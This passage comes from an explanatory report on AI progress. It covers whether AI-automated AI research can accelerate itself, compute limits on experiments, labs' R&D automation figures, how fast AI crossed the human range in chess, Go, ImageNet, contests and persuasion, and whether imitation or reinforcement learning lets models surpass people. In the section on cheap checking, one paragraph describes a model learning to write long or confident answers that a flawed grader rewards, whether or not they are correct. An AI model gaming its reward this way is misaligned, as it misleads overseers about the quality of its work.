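However, an average over 16 points can hide a recent increase. Suppose AI made research 1.5 times as fast after the first 11 points and four times as fast after all 16. The average gain would still be 9% per point, but over the last five points it would be about 20%, well above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues expect the effect per point to be rising, because the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. Their result is therefore evidence that the loop wasn't self-sustaining on average between early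 2025 and spring 2026, but much weaker evidence about late 2026.

Crossing the threshold wouldn't guarantee a long acceleration, either. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use half of the compute, and AI reduces the compute needed for one of them by a factor of 100. The total falls by slightly less than half, and further improvements to that process save almost no compute. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts" of this kind, because AI will help more with some parts of model training than with others. The calculation also assumes that software and compute are interchangeable, which is wrong if innovations are scale-dependent.

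Even if the software loop is too weak by itself, it could still speed up progress when combined with spending on chips. Better models bring in more revenue, which companies use to buy more chips. Cunningham and colleagues show that this spending adds to the software loop and could push the total over the threshold. In that case, AI researchers would increase the demand for compute.

### Can more researchers replace experiments?

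An AI researcher with a promising idea still has to test it. At the chip speed and price given earlier, a test one-thousandth the size of Grok 4's training run would occupy 10,000 chips for about two days and cost around $900,000. A full-size test would cost more than $900 million. A company with a million AI researchers could produce far more ideas than it had chips to test.

How much this slows progress depends on whether labour can replace experiments. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If labour becomes 1% more expensive relative to compute, σ is the percentage by which companies raise the amount of compute they use per worker. One common formula for research effort F, with compute K, labour L and equal weights, is:

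F = (½K^((σ−1)/σ) + ½L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

When σ is 1, this becomes the square root of K × L. The table shows how research effort grows if K stays at 1 and a company adds researchers.

| Number of researchers | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10× | 1.8× | 3.2× | 4.3× |
| 1,000× | 2.0× | 32× | 266× |

If σ is below 1, research effort on fixed hardware has a ceiling. At a σ of 0.5, for example, no number of AI researchers can more than double it. Progress could then keep accelerating only if software improvements made ideas so much easier to find that a constant number of human researchers would also have produced an acceleration. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, find this fairly implausible. If σ is above 1, a self-sustaining acceleration is possible, provided the return to research is high enough.

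Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate σ from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. When they counted research compute in FLOP, σ was 2.58, which means labour can easily replace compute. When they counted the number of experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest models, σ was −0.10. σ can't be negative in their model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ were zero, extra researchers would be useless without extra experiments.

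The results conflict because, relative to wages, a FLOP became much cheaper while a near-frontier experiment became more expensive. As the price of a FLOP fell, companies bought so much more compute that wages became a smaller share of their spending, as we'd expect if compute and labour can replace each other. Experiments became more expensive because training runs grew even faster than compute got cheaper. Companies still put a growing share of their money into compute, as they would if they had no good substitute for experiments.

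The data can't show which version is right, with only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu also had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024, that every company always used one-third as much compute for research as for training. This keeps the number of possible frontier experiments the same every year, and they concede that it could make the second estimate badly wrong. It also implies that training took three-quarters of the combined total, far above Denain and Wu's 9.6% for OpenAI in 2024, though the two figures may define training differently.

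People who doubt that experiments are a hard limit reply that AI researchers could get more from the same chips by thinking harder about which ideas to test, designing better tests, or running smaller ones. If a researcher can reliably predict full-scale results from runs one-thousandth the size, the same chips allow a thousand tests instead of one. Developers already use scaling laws to make similar predictions.

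A one-time gain of this sort raises the limit but doesn't remove it. To keep accelerating, AI researchers would have to keep getting better at learning from small tests. Better software doesn't help much here, because it reduces the compute needed for small tests and full training runs by the same factor. Small tests also work poorly for innovations whose effects depend on scale. However, if companies stopped enlarging their training runs, near-frontier experiments would stop needing more and more compute. That growth was the main reason these experiments looked like such a tight limit in Whitfill and Wu's data.

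### How much AI research does AI do now?

Whitfill and Wu cite an early example of AI improving AI, in which Google DeepMind's agent AlphaEvolve found improvements that cut the training time of language models by 1%. Companies have since reported much wider use of AI in AI development, but nearly all of the figures are their own. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argues that public benchmarks can't show how far AI is speeding up its own development, so the evidence has to come from inside companies. CSET's *When AI Builds AI* describes companies' disclosures as patchy and voluntary, and warns that it may be difficult to detect an intelligence explosion in advance or to rule one out.

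The most detailed figures are in Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, published in September 2026. Raj's *AI is now building AI* describes the index's scale, which Epoch AI developed. It runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (AI works with no human in the loop). At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, where Anthropic says Claude "leads", AI does most of the task from a high-level prompt and a person supervises. Anthropic reported that 26% of its AI research and development was at AL4 or above in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

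Anthropic also used Claude to produce the ratings. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, the company collected about 15,000 tasks from work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into a hierarchy with 378 categories at the lowest level. Claude looked into how staff did each kind of task, and a separate Claude model assigned the automation level. Anthropic hasn't published the list of tasks or their individual ratings, as Tadepalli notes, so outsiders can't check the result.

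Even if the ratings are accurate, we can't infer from them how much AI speeds up research. If 26% of the work took no time and the rest took as long as before, research would go only 1.35 times as fast. AI also helps with much of the rest, so the true figure could be higher, but people still have to supervise the work that Claude leads. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review has already become the constraint at Anthropic, because Claude produces so much code. Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, yet reported only a fourfold gain in productivity.

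OpenAI announced in September 2026 that, by its own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern". It uses the term for a system that can, under human direction, do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the company's research priorities. Help Net Security reported that OpenAI's agents needed human intervention in more than half of the four- to eight-hour tasks they successfully completed. An assistant that needs this much help can still save a lot of time, but it can't multiply a company's research staff as the simple loop requires.

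Some evidence suggests that AI's research judgement is improving too. Anthropic compared its models' research decisions with those of its staff. Cunningham and colleagues report that Claude Mythos Preview made the better choice 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for Claude models released in 2025. However, choosing well between options in an existing project is easier than running a whole project.

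*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., 2026) reports a test of AI agents on whole research projects. Kirgis and colleagues gave the agents the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, with six days and thousands of dollars of compute for each question. The agents did all the engineering without human help but made no substantial progress on the research questions. The researchers who wrote the original papers judged the results and rejected both of the agents' papers.

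The human papers were unpublished, so the agents couldn't have learned the answers in training. The judges also knew the questions better than ordinary reviewers would. But two projects are too few to estimate how often AI research fails. The main agents used Claude Opus 4.8, and GPT-5.6 Sol produced similar results on one of the papers. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released stronger models, but as of October 2026, no one has published a repeat of the test with them.

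If AI can do the engineering but not yet the research, we expect it to find easy improvements cheaply and then run out of them. METR found this pattern when it had agents speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that people compete to train as fast as possible. The agents' first improvements were cheap, but progress nearly stopped after a few thousand dollars per run. Human contributors cost roughly $2,500 for each 1% speed-up, and their returns diminished much more slowly. The result for agents comes from a single run, and stronger models may get further before they stall.

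AI researchers also need compute. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at Anthropic at any one time in August 2026. On a fixed stock of chips, each additional agent leaves less compute for experiments and training. A company would therefore have to stop adding AI researchers well before it ran out of tasks for them, unless they made its software more efficient fast enough to offset the chips they used.

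## How quickly has AI crossed the human range in single skills?

Some forecasters expected AI to spend little time near human level because they thought the human range was narrow. If so, an AI improving steadily would go from matching the least able people to surpassing the most able almost at once. We can check this idea one skill at a time using the histories of chess programs, image classifiers and other systems.

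### The village idiot and Einstein

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first writers to warn that advanced AI could be dangerous, gave the best-known version of the argument in *My Childhood Role Model*, a 2008 essay on the site Read the Sequences. He drew two scales of intelligence. The first, which he thinks we use in everyday life, runs from the "village idiot" to Einstein. On the second, a mouse, a chimpanzee, the village idiot and Einstein are all near the left end, with the last two almost in the same place, and the line continues far to the right.

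Yudkowsky's reason is that human brains are so alike. Einstein and the village idiot both have a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum, and any genetic differences between them are minor adjustments to the same design. The difference in design between the village idiot and a chimpanzee is far larger. Yudkowsky recalls that the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter disagreed when he saw the diagram in 2006, saying that Einstein should be "way off on the right".

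Nick Bostrom used the same comparison in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* to explain why AI progress might take people by surprise. Observers might regard an AI as stupid for years while it steadily improved, then mistake that steady progress for a sudden jump when it passed the village idiot and Einstein in quick succession.

The argument combines the claim that minds far more intelligent than Einstein are possible with the claim that developers will need little time to get from an AI like the village idiot to an AI like Einstein. The first could easily be true even if the second is false. Yudkowsky's diagram has no units, and the distances on it are differences in brain design, not years of work. To forecast from it, we have to assume that if small changes separate two human brains, small changes will also separate the two AIs, and that developers will find those changes quickly.

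This assumption is doubtful. A small change in design can have a large effect on performance and can be hard to find. Also, many differences in human performance don't come from brain design. A chess beginner and a world champion have the same kind of brain, but the champion has practised for years. An AI has to acquire that skill too, and how long this takes depends on how people build AI.

### Grace's reply

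Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a group that researches how AI is likely to develop, answered the second claim with historical evidence in *The slow traversal of 'human-level'* (2015). Chess programs took about four decades to go from beating beginners to beating Garry Kasparov, then the world champion, and backgammon programs took about two decades to make similar progress. Machine translation and self-driving cars also seemed to be moving gradually through the range of human skill. Grace found fewer clear cases where AI crossed that range in only years, and most of those were easy or narrow problems such as arithmetic.

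*Where the Falling Einstein Meets the Rising Mouse* describes Grace's evidence against a fast crossing as "overall very convincing". Its author had previously found the argument for a fast crossing very convincing and thought the data supported it.

Grace also explained why chess might be a poor guide to general AI. Her explanation uses Elo ratings, which measure the strength of chess players. If one player's rating is d points higher than another's, the formula predicts that the stronger player will score 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)) points per game, where a win counts as 1 and a draw as half. Chess programs gained only 30 to 60 points from each doubling of hardware, so a program would score 54 to 59% against a copy of itself on half the hardware. Grace estimated that a human brain gains about 300 points from each doubling in size, which corresponds to a score of 85%. Her calculation has three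 steps:

1. The standard deviation of human brain size is about 10% of the average, so a doubling is a change of about seven standard deviations on a logarithmic scale.
2. Brain size has a correlation of about 1/3 with intelligence, so a doubling goes with a gain of roughly two standard deviations in intelligence.
3. One standard deviation in chess performance is about 300 points. If intelligence explains about half of the differences between players, two standard deviations of intelligence add about 300 points.

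Grace calls this estimate very rough and each of the correlations problematic. Nobody has a brain seven standard deviations larger than average, and a correlation among people doesn't show that a larger brain would make someone a better player. But the difference between the two figures is large enough to matter even if the second is wrong by a factor of two.

Human chess ratings run from about 800 for a beginner to a record 2882, a range of 2,082 points. At 30 to 60 points per doubling of compute, crossing that range through hardware alone would take 35 to 69 doublings, while at 300 points it would take seven. If developers quadrupled their compute every year, as they have roughly done with their largest training runs, the crossing would take 17 to 35 years at the lower rates and three and a half years at the higher one. We can therefore learn little about general AI from the history of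 chess unless general AI gains about as much from extra compute as chess programs did, and Grace did not settle whether it does.

### Six skills with dates

AI Impacts later tried to date the crossing in a number of skills. The table gives six of its cases.

| Skill | Start | End | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 1957: a program plays like a beginner | 2006: a program has a higher rating than any human | 49 |
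| Go | Before 1987: programs beat beginners | 2017: a program beats the top-ranked player | Over 30 |
| English draughts (checkers) | About 1956: a program probably beats beginners | 1994: a program draws six games with the world champion | About 38 |
| StarCraft (a video game) | 1998: programs can probably beat new players | 2018: a program beats a strong professional | About 20 |
| ImageNet (naming what is in a picture) | 2012: a program beats untrained people | 2015: a program beats a trained person | 3 |
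| Diabetic retinopathy (finding an eye disease in photographs) | 1996: a program is just below specialists | 2016: a program matches specialists | 20 |

Chess has the best data, and AI took between 40 and 56 years to cross the human range there, depending on which start and end dates are used. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) takes its start date from an unsourced graph, and another unsourced graph shows a machine above 1000 points in about 1950. The end date is better established. IBM's Deep Blue beat Kasparov in a match in 1997, but winning one match doesn't prove that it was the stronger player overall. In 2006, a program called Rybka reached a rating of 2902, above Kasparov's best of 2851. *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* shows another program, Shredder 9, passing human level by 2005.

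Elo ratings have no upper limit, so they can also measure chess programs' progress beyond the best humans. Programs gained about 43 points per year between 1957 and 2006, and about 47 per year after leaving the human range, with the best program reaching 3558 by July 2020. Their rate of progress therefore stayed about the same as they passed human level. Human and machine ratings come from mostly separate groups of players, so comparing them is approximate, but the Elo formula predicts that the highest-rated human in history would score about 2% against that program. Chess supports Yudkowsky's claim about how much room there is above human ability, but contradicts the claim about speed.

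In draughts, AI had less room to improve beyond the best humans. According to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts*, researchers proved in 2007 that perfect play by both sides leads to a draw, only 13 years after the program Chinook drew six games in a row with the champion, Marion Tinsley. The start and end dates for crossing the human range are both uncertain. The start date is based on a program that Arthur Samuel showed on television in 1956, whose exact strength nobody recorded. The end date is based on Chinook winning the title, but it won because Tinsley withdrew with pancreatic cancer, and it never beat him.

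Go programs improved much less evenly than chess programs. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) relies on informed guesses for the early years, because the programs rarely played in human tournaments. The last stretch was very fast. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, the top-ranked player, in May 2017. In October, DeepMind announced a version that had won 89 of 100 games against the one that beat him. That win rate implies a gain of about 360 Elo points, which would have taken chess programs more than eight years at their average pace. Go programs had spent nearly three decades below the best humans by the time AlphaGo appeared, but people who began following computer Go then saw AI surpass those players quickly.

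### How the choice of end points changes the answer

The StarCraft case stops below the top of the human range. *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft* (Korzekwa, 2020) ends with the victory of DeepMind's AlphaStar over a professional who seems to have placed 13th in that year's world championship circuit. Some people dispute that AlphaStar had reached even that level. *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans* (Korzekwa, 2019) describes complaints that it won because it could control the game faster and more accurately than any person. Korzekwa thinks this is mostly right, though he finds the comparison harder than it looks. If AlphaStar had been limited to human speed, the crossing would probably have ended later.

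The ImageNet crossing was the shortest, partly because it covers so little of the human range. In this test, a person or program gets five guesses at which of 1,000 categories a picture belongs to. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) bases the lower end of the range on its own trial with five people, who got between 74% and 89% right, with a median of 81%. In 2012 a neural network called AlexNet got 84.7% right, above the median but below the best of the five. The upper end is the 94.9% scored by one person who had practised on a few hundred images. A program passed that score in 2015. Hardly anyone practises this task, so we don't know how well a gifted person would do after years of training.

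*AI Performance on Human Tasks* gives different dates for the same contest. It defines average human performance as the trained person's error rate, beginner level as about twice that rate, and superhuman as half of it. By these definitions, AI reached beginner level in 2013, average in 2015 and superhuman in 2017. The other source has AI leaving the human range in 2015, when it was only average by these definitions.

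In poker, according to the same source, the dates depend on the version of the game. Programs were better than average at limit hold'em, which has fixed bet sizes, in 1997 and unbeatable at the two-player version 18 years later, in 2015. They didn't clearly beat leading professionals at two-player hold'em without bet limits until 2017. They first did so at the six-player version, the most popular form, in 2019.

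Another problem is that one skill can need more than one score, as in medical diagnosis. A test's sensitivity is the share of sick patients it identifies, and its specificity is the share of healthy patients it clears. A program that calls everyone sick has perfect sensitivity but is useless. In *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in diabetic retinopathy*, Johnson puts the average for specialists at 82% sensitivity and 95% specificity. The first program, in 1996, had 88.4% sensitivity and 83.5% specificity, so it found more of the sick patients than the average specialist but raised many more false alarms. Google's 2016 program had 97.5% sensitivity and 93.4% specificity, which was still slightly below the specialists' average for specificity.

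Johnson writes that this crossing took about ten years, but the dates are 20 years apart. Either figure covers only the top of the human range, because the first program was already close to the specialists and an untrained person would do far worse. The 20 years therefore aren't comparable with the 49 years for chess.

The definition of human level used here starts from a competent professional, not a beginner, so it also covers only part of the range. Even so, chess programs took more than a decade to cross that part. AI Impacts puts professional chess at a rating of about 2200, and Rybka's rating in 2006 was about 700 points higher. At the average pace of 43 points per year, a gain of that size would take 16 years. *A closer look at chess scalings* gives the best program in 1984 a rating of 1631, which implies a pace of about 58 points per year from then to 2006. At that pace, the gain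 would take 12 years.

### Why some crossings took so much longer

End points explain only part of the difference between three years and 49. Another reason is that chess and draughts programs started in the 1950s, when computers were extremely slow, and their progress depended on better ones. If hardware doubled in power every two years, gains of 30 to 60 Elo points per doubling would account for 15 to 30 of the 43 points that chess programs gained each year. The rest would have come from better programs. When the ImageNet contest started in 2010, researchers already had fast graphics chips and a collection of labelled pictures that hadn't existed a few years earlier, and deep neural networks could make good use of both.

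A change of method can also bring years of progress at once, as it did for Go and image classification. The time AI takes to cross the human range looks short if this happens while AI is inside that range, but is unchanged if AI is well below or well above it.

The table includes only skills where AI has already surpassed people, because we can't measure a full crossing otherwise. It omits skills that AI has slowly improved at for decades without surpassing people, which makes crossings look faster than they are on average. Researchers also seldom date the crossing for skills such as arithmetic, where machines outperformed people almost as soon as they could do the task at all. Leaving those out makes crossings look slower. The six cases were chosen for convenience, so their average would mean little.

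### Crossing times for recent models

Most of these systems could do only one thing, but there is enough evidence to put together a similar record for several skills of today's general models. These comparisons are less consistent, and in several of them companies tested their own models.

Programming contests provide the longest series of results. In February 2022, DeepMind reported that its AlphaCode system performed slightly below the median competitor on Codeforces, a popular contest site. Just over three and a half years later, in September 2025, OpenAI said its models had solved all 12 problems at the world finals of the ICPC, the leading contest for university teams, where the best human team solved 11. General models may have crossed more of the range in less time, since OpenAI placed GPT-4o, released in May 2024, at only the 11th percentile on Codeforces. But these are the companies'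 own results, and contest problems are short and come with exact tests. OpenAI also used more than one model and wasn't limited to one computer, while the members of each student team had to share one.

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a contest for the best school mathematicians, covers only the top of the human range, because most adults would score close to zero. In July 2024, Google DeepMind's systems scored 28 of 42 points, one point short of a gold medal. People had to translate the problems into a formal language first, and the systems took up to three days on some of them. A year later, Google DeepMind and OpenAI each reported a score of 35, enough for gold, from models that read the problems in ordinary language and kept to the contest's time limit. The contest's graders marked Google DeepMind's answers, and OpenAI hired former medallists to mark its own. Five students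 scored a perfect 42 that year, so AI was still within the human range in 2025. Models have improved a great deal since then.

AI moved faster still on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles in which the solver works out a rule from a few examples. In the nine months from May 2025 to February 2026, the best AI score rose from 3.0% to 84.6%, well above the 60% that human test-takers averaged. This isn't a full crossing of the human range, since some people do much better than average. ARC-AGI-2 also can't measure much further progress, because models now score so near the maximum. The ICPC result has the same limitation, since a system that solves every problem could be slightly or vastly better than the best team.

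In April 2024, Anthropic found that people were about as persuaded by arguments from Claude 3 Opus as by arguments other people had written. In June 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues reported in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. Together, the studies suggest that AI went from matching ordinary writers at persuasion to surpassing experts in about two years, though they used different tasks and the second is a preprint.

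AI has been slower to cross the human range in forecasting. When the Forecasting Research Institute began an ongoing comparison in 2024, the best models did worse than members of the public. By October 2025 they beat the public but still did worse than superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting events. Extrapolating the trend, the institute estimated that the best models would match superforecasters in late 2026, with a margin of error of more than a year. A system from the company Mantic came eighth in a 2025 tournament against hundreds of human forecasters.

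| Skill | Part of the human range | Time | Main caution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming contests | About the median competitor to above the best team | 3.6 years | Company claims; maximum score reached |
| IMO | Silver medal to gold medal | 1 year | Partly a company claim; very small part of the range |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Near zero to above the average test-taker | 9 months | Nearly saturated; top of the range unclear |
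| Persuasion | Ordinary writers to champion debaters | About 2 years | Different tasks at each end |
| Forecasting | Below the public to between the public and superforecasters | About 1 year | Crossing unfinished in October 2025 |

These times are much shorter than the decades for board games, even allowing for the different end points. Faster growth in compute is one likely reason. The compute used in the largest training runs grows by a factor of four to five per year, so it doubles about every five to six months, or seven to eight times in three and a half years. In chess, where compute doubled every two years, that many doublings would take about 15 years. If crossing times depend on compute in this way, they should get longer when growth in compute slows, unless better software makes up the difference. Recent models have also learned from enormous amounts of human writing, so they start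 with a lot of knowledge that chess programs lacked.

### What Yudkowsky conceded

In 2025, someone wrote on X that the chart with the "tiny gap between village idiot and Einstein" had turned out to be completely wrong. Yudkowsky agreed that he had underestimated the distance, "at least partially out of youthful idealism", but said he had won a bet against people who expected slower progress. He seems to have meant his prediction that AI had a fair chance of winning gold at the IMO by the end of 2025. He added that the crossing had taken less than 7% of AI's 75-year history, or about five years, and that AI had arguably only reached the village idiot's level with GPT-4o or o1, both released in 2024.

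Buck Shlegeris, who leads Redwood Research, then started a discussion of this reply on the forum LessWrong. He wrote that he had long seen the chart as the clearest example of Yudkowsky and his colleagues being wrong about AI, and that they had never publicly addressed it. Another commenter objected that the essay was about how much room there is above human level, and that recent progress hadn't disproved its point. Shlegeris accepted this and called his reading sloppy. Yudkowsky answered that Shlegeris didn't need to take anything back, because he had indeed meant that he himself was wrong about how long AI would take to get from "apparently a village idiot" to "apparently Einstein".

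So Yudkowsky gave up the claim about time but still held the one about room. The size of his error depends on what he originally predicted. Five years is short compared with the history of AI, or with the time AI took to cross the human range in chess. But Yudkowsky had earlier written that he expected a sudden local jump in capability, at some point in AI's development, over "weeks or hours rather than years or decades". Some participants remembered the people around him expecting AI to go from being nearly useless at intellectual work to overpowering humanity within months at most. Five years is very slow compared with those predictions. Others replied that the predicted jump concerned AI more advanced than today's, so it might still happen.

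Another defence is that the crossing may be slow because of how language models work, and not because human minds are far apart. Pretraining text comes mostly from ordinary people and rarely from people like Einstein, so imitating it may bring a model quickly to an ordinary level, after which developers have to work much harder for each improvement. An AI that learned by itself from the start might not slow down there. A related argument is that models make up for limited intelligence with vast knowledge, so a model can do as well as a person on many tests without being as intelligent.

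Both arguments could be right, but they make the original claim much harder to test, because any slow crossing could be blamed on the wrong kind of AI. If the imitation argument is right, progress should also slow once models reach the level of ordinary people. There is little sign of this in programming contests or persuasion, where models went on to match or beat experts within a few years. This may be because RL doesn't depend on human examples of the same quality.

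### From single skills to general ability

Grace argued in 2015 that if AI crosses the human range gradually in many separate skills, at different times, it will probably not cross the range much faster in those skills combined. She also saw no clear reason why a more general method should progress faster than a narrow one. Her first point still seems right, but recent models weaken the second, since they have crossed large parts of the range in several skills within a few years.

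Suppose that a general system needs five skills, and that AI takes three years to cross the human range in each. It enters the range for the first skill in year 0 and for another skill every two years, until it enters the last in year 8. Suppose also that it reaches the level of a competent professional halfway through each crossing. If we call competence at most of the skills human level, AI would reach human level after five and a half years, when it became competent at the third skill. It would surpass the best humans at all five after 11 years. It would therefore stay near human level for five and a half years, although no single skill took more than three. If AI had entered the range for all five skills at the same time, it would have stayed near human level for only a year and a half.

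How long AI stays near human level can therefore depend more on the time between crossings in different skills than on how long each crossing takes. For the games in the AI Impacts table, AI finished crossing the human range between 1994 and 2018, and each game needed its own program. The recent crossings in mathematics, programming, puzzles and persuasion are much closer together, as we'd expect if one kind of model improves at many things at once. This is evidence that AI would stay near human level for less time than the board games suggest.

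But researchers can only measure a crossing on tasks where they can score both people and machines, and those tasks tend to be short and well defined. Ten years ago, programs matched specialists at spotting one eye disease in photographs, but that is only a small part of an eye doctor's job. A contest problem takes a few hours at most, while much professional work takes weeks and has no answer key, which is why METR measures time horizons. We have no comparable crossing times for managing a project, running a company or choosing a good research question. If AI enters the human range for those skills much later, it could be far better than people at most of the skills in these tables for years before it surpasses people overall.

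## Why is AI above human level at some tasks and below it at others?

A language model first learns to predict human writing and then practises tasks that a computer can mark. Writing records some human skills much better than others, and computers can mark only some kinds of work. If developers find no other way to teach the skills that this training teaches poorly, AI could stay at or below human level in some fields for years while it moves far ahead of people in others.

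### Can a model outperform the people it learned from?

One reason to expect AI to stall near human level is that it learns from people. In pretraining, a model gets the lowest loss by predicting what people would write, including their mistakes. A model that perfectly imitated a mediocre lawyer would therefore be no better at legal work than that lawyer.

The history of AlphaGo partly supports this argument. The early versions learned to predict the moves of strong human players before they improved by playing against themselves. AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind announced in October 2017, started with only the rules and at first played random moves. It played 4.9 million games against itself in three days and learned from which side won. It then won 100 games to none against the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. A similar network that DeepMind trained on human games was better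 at predicting human moves, but the self-taught system overtook it in playing strength within a day.

AlphaGo Zero didn't need human examples to learn Go, and they may have been a handicap. It could learn without them because it had exact rules, a definite winner for every game and as many games as it had time to play, none of which is available to a model learning to practise law.

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) tested in *Transcendence* whether a model can surpass people by imitation alone. They trained small models on records of chess games from the website Lichess, using only players rated below a set limit. The models learned to predict the next character in each record, without seeing a board or being given the rules or the players' ratings. A model trained on players rated up to 1000 and another trained on players rated up to 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500.

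They did so only when they always played the move they gave the highest probability. Suppose weak players in some position find the best move 40% of the time and otherwise choose one of six bad moves, each 10% of the time. A model that learns these percentages and picks moves at random in those proportions will blunder as often as the players do. If it always picks the most common move, it will play the best move every time, because the players' mistakes are spread over six different moves.

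The vote doesn't help if most of the players make the same mistake. A third model, trained on players rated up to 1500, did not surpass them. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a player rated 1000 resembles a player rated 1500 who makes random errors, but that a player rated 1500 differs from one rated 2000 in more than random errors. In common positions, the stronger players' moves were also less varied, which left less random error to remove. The researchers stress that removing errors is not evidence that a model can find solutions beyond the best human experts.

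A model can also outperform the people it learns from by combining what different people know. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested this using many invented facts about fictional people and places, and simulated experts who each knew some of the facts and were wrong about the rest. With 100 experts who were each right about only 20% of the facts, a model trained on their writing answered more than 80% of questions correctly, because the experts agreed when they were right but gave scattered answers when they were wrong. In another test, where each expert knew only 1% or 10% of the facts, the model could still become highly accurate if there were enough experts and they wrote mostly about what they knew.

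Abreu and colleagues also describe how a model might answer questions that none of its sources could. If one expert knows where an inventor was born and another knows which language people speak in that town, a model that has learned both facts may be able to work out the inventor's first language.

This helps explain why language models know more than any individual. Chemists mostly write about chemistry and lawyers about law, so a model can learn both subjects from people who know them. This gives much less reason to expect a model to surpass the best lawyers, because their work is a tiny part of the training text and their errors may not be random.

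Eliezer Yudkowsky made the stronger argument in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023) that predicting a text can be harder than writing it. Someone can multiply 101 by 103, write down 10,403 and then list the two numbers that produced it. A model that reads from left to right gets 10,403 first, so it has to factor the number to predict what follows, and factoring is harder than multiplying. Likewise, a scientist can report the result of an experiment by looking at it, but a model that predicts the report would have to know enough about the world to work out the result. Pretraining would therefore keep rewarding improvements well beyond human ability.

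But a model won't necessarily acquire an ability just because training rewards it. Yudkowsky himself didn't expect language models to learn to factor large numbers this way. A rare and difficult prediction contributes little to the average loss, so a model of limited size may do better by learning thousands of easier patterns instead. Training on human data doesn't strictly limit AI to human level, but the experiments give little evidence that imitation alone would take AI past the best people in a field.

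### Why cheap checking matters

To go further, a model needs to try things and find out which work. Reinforcement learning lets it do this, and works best when checking an attempt takes almost no effort.

In experiments by Khatri and colleagues, a model wrote 16 solutions to each of about 53,000 maths problems, which comes to about 850,000 solutions in one pass through the set. A program can mark them almost instantly. If the model wrote legal briefs instead, and an expert spent ten minutes marking each one, marking one pass would take about 141,000 hours, or 70 years of full-time work, and cost $14 million at $100 an hour.

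Developers can reduce this cost by training another model to imitate human graders, or by having it mark answers against written criteria. But the model in training makes hundreds of thousands of attempts, and RL strengthens whatever scores well. If the grader gives higher scores to long or confident answers, the model will learn to write them whether or not they are correct. Scores based on chess results or computer-checked proofs are much harder to earn with bad work.

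Much of the record so far fits the idea that AI improves faster at tasks whose results are easy to check. AI has advanced fastest in games, programming and mathematics, where a program can usually check whether an attempt succeeded. In forecasting, where a question can take months to resolve, the best models were still behind the best human forecasters in October 2025. Persuasion fits less well, because AI has out-persuaded champion debaters even though no program can reliably measure an argument's effect on a listener. Pretraining on the arguments of millions of people may have given models most of what they needed, or broad knowledge may be a bigger advantage in a debate than in other work.

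### Does practice teach a model anything new?

The results from Cheng and colleagues described earlier did not settle whether RL mainly makes a model more reliable at what it could already do. If it does, ability would still depend on pretraining even in fields where answers are easy to check, and the advantage of those fields might soon run out.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* using pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. Suppose a model solves a problem in 1% of attempts, and RL raises this to 50%. With one attempt, the trained model is 50 times as likely to succeed. With 256 attempts, the original model has a 92% chance of at least one success, so the difference nearly disappears. If RL had taught the model to solve problems it could never solve before, the difference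 would remain however many attempts the original model made.

In experiments by Yue and colleagues, RL-trained models did better than the original models with one attempt per problem, but the original models caught up after tens or hundreds of attempts and then overtook them on every maths benchmark. On one of these, Minerva, an original model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems than its RL-trained version when each had 128 attempts. Yue and colleagues conclude that RL made good solutions more likely but narrowed the range of problems the model could solve. Training on a stronger model's solutions did add new abilities.

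A model with hundreds of attempts may guess the right number, so the researchers read the solutions to the hardest problems that the models had solved in GSM8K, a set of school maths questions. The original model had answered 25 of these correctly and had written at least one valid solution for 24 of them. The researchers found the same pattern in programming, where passing every test by luck is nearly impossible.

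In ordinary RL, a model learns nothing from a problem if all its attempts fail. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) added a small amount of teaching. In each of three rounds, they gave a model 256 attempts at every problem and picked ten that it rarely solved and ten that it never solved. They trained it on a teacher's worked solutions to those 20 problems, then continued with RL. Across five models, ordinary RL lowered the share of test problems solved within 256 attempts by an average of 0.5 percentage points, while RL with the worked solutions raised it by 9.8 points. A few worked solutions can therefore substantially increase the range of problems a model can solve, provided someone can already solve the problems used for teaching.

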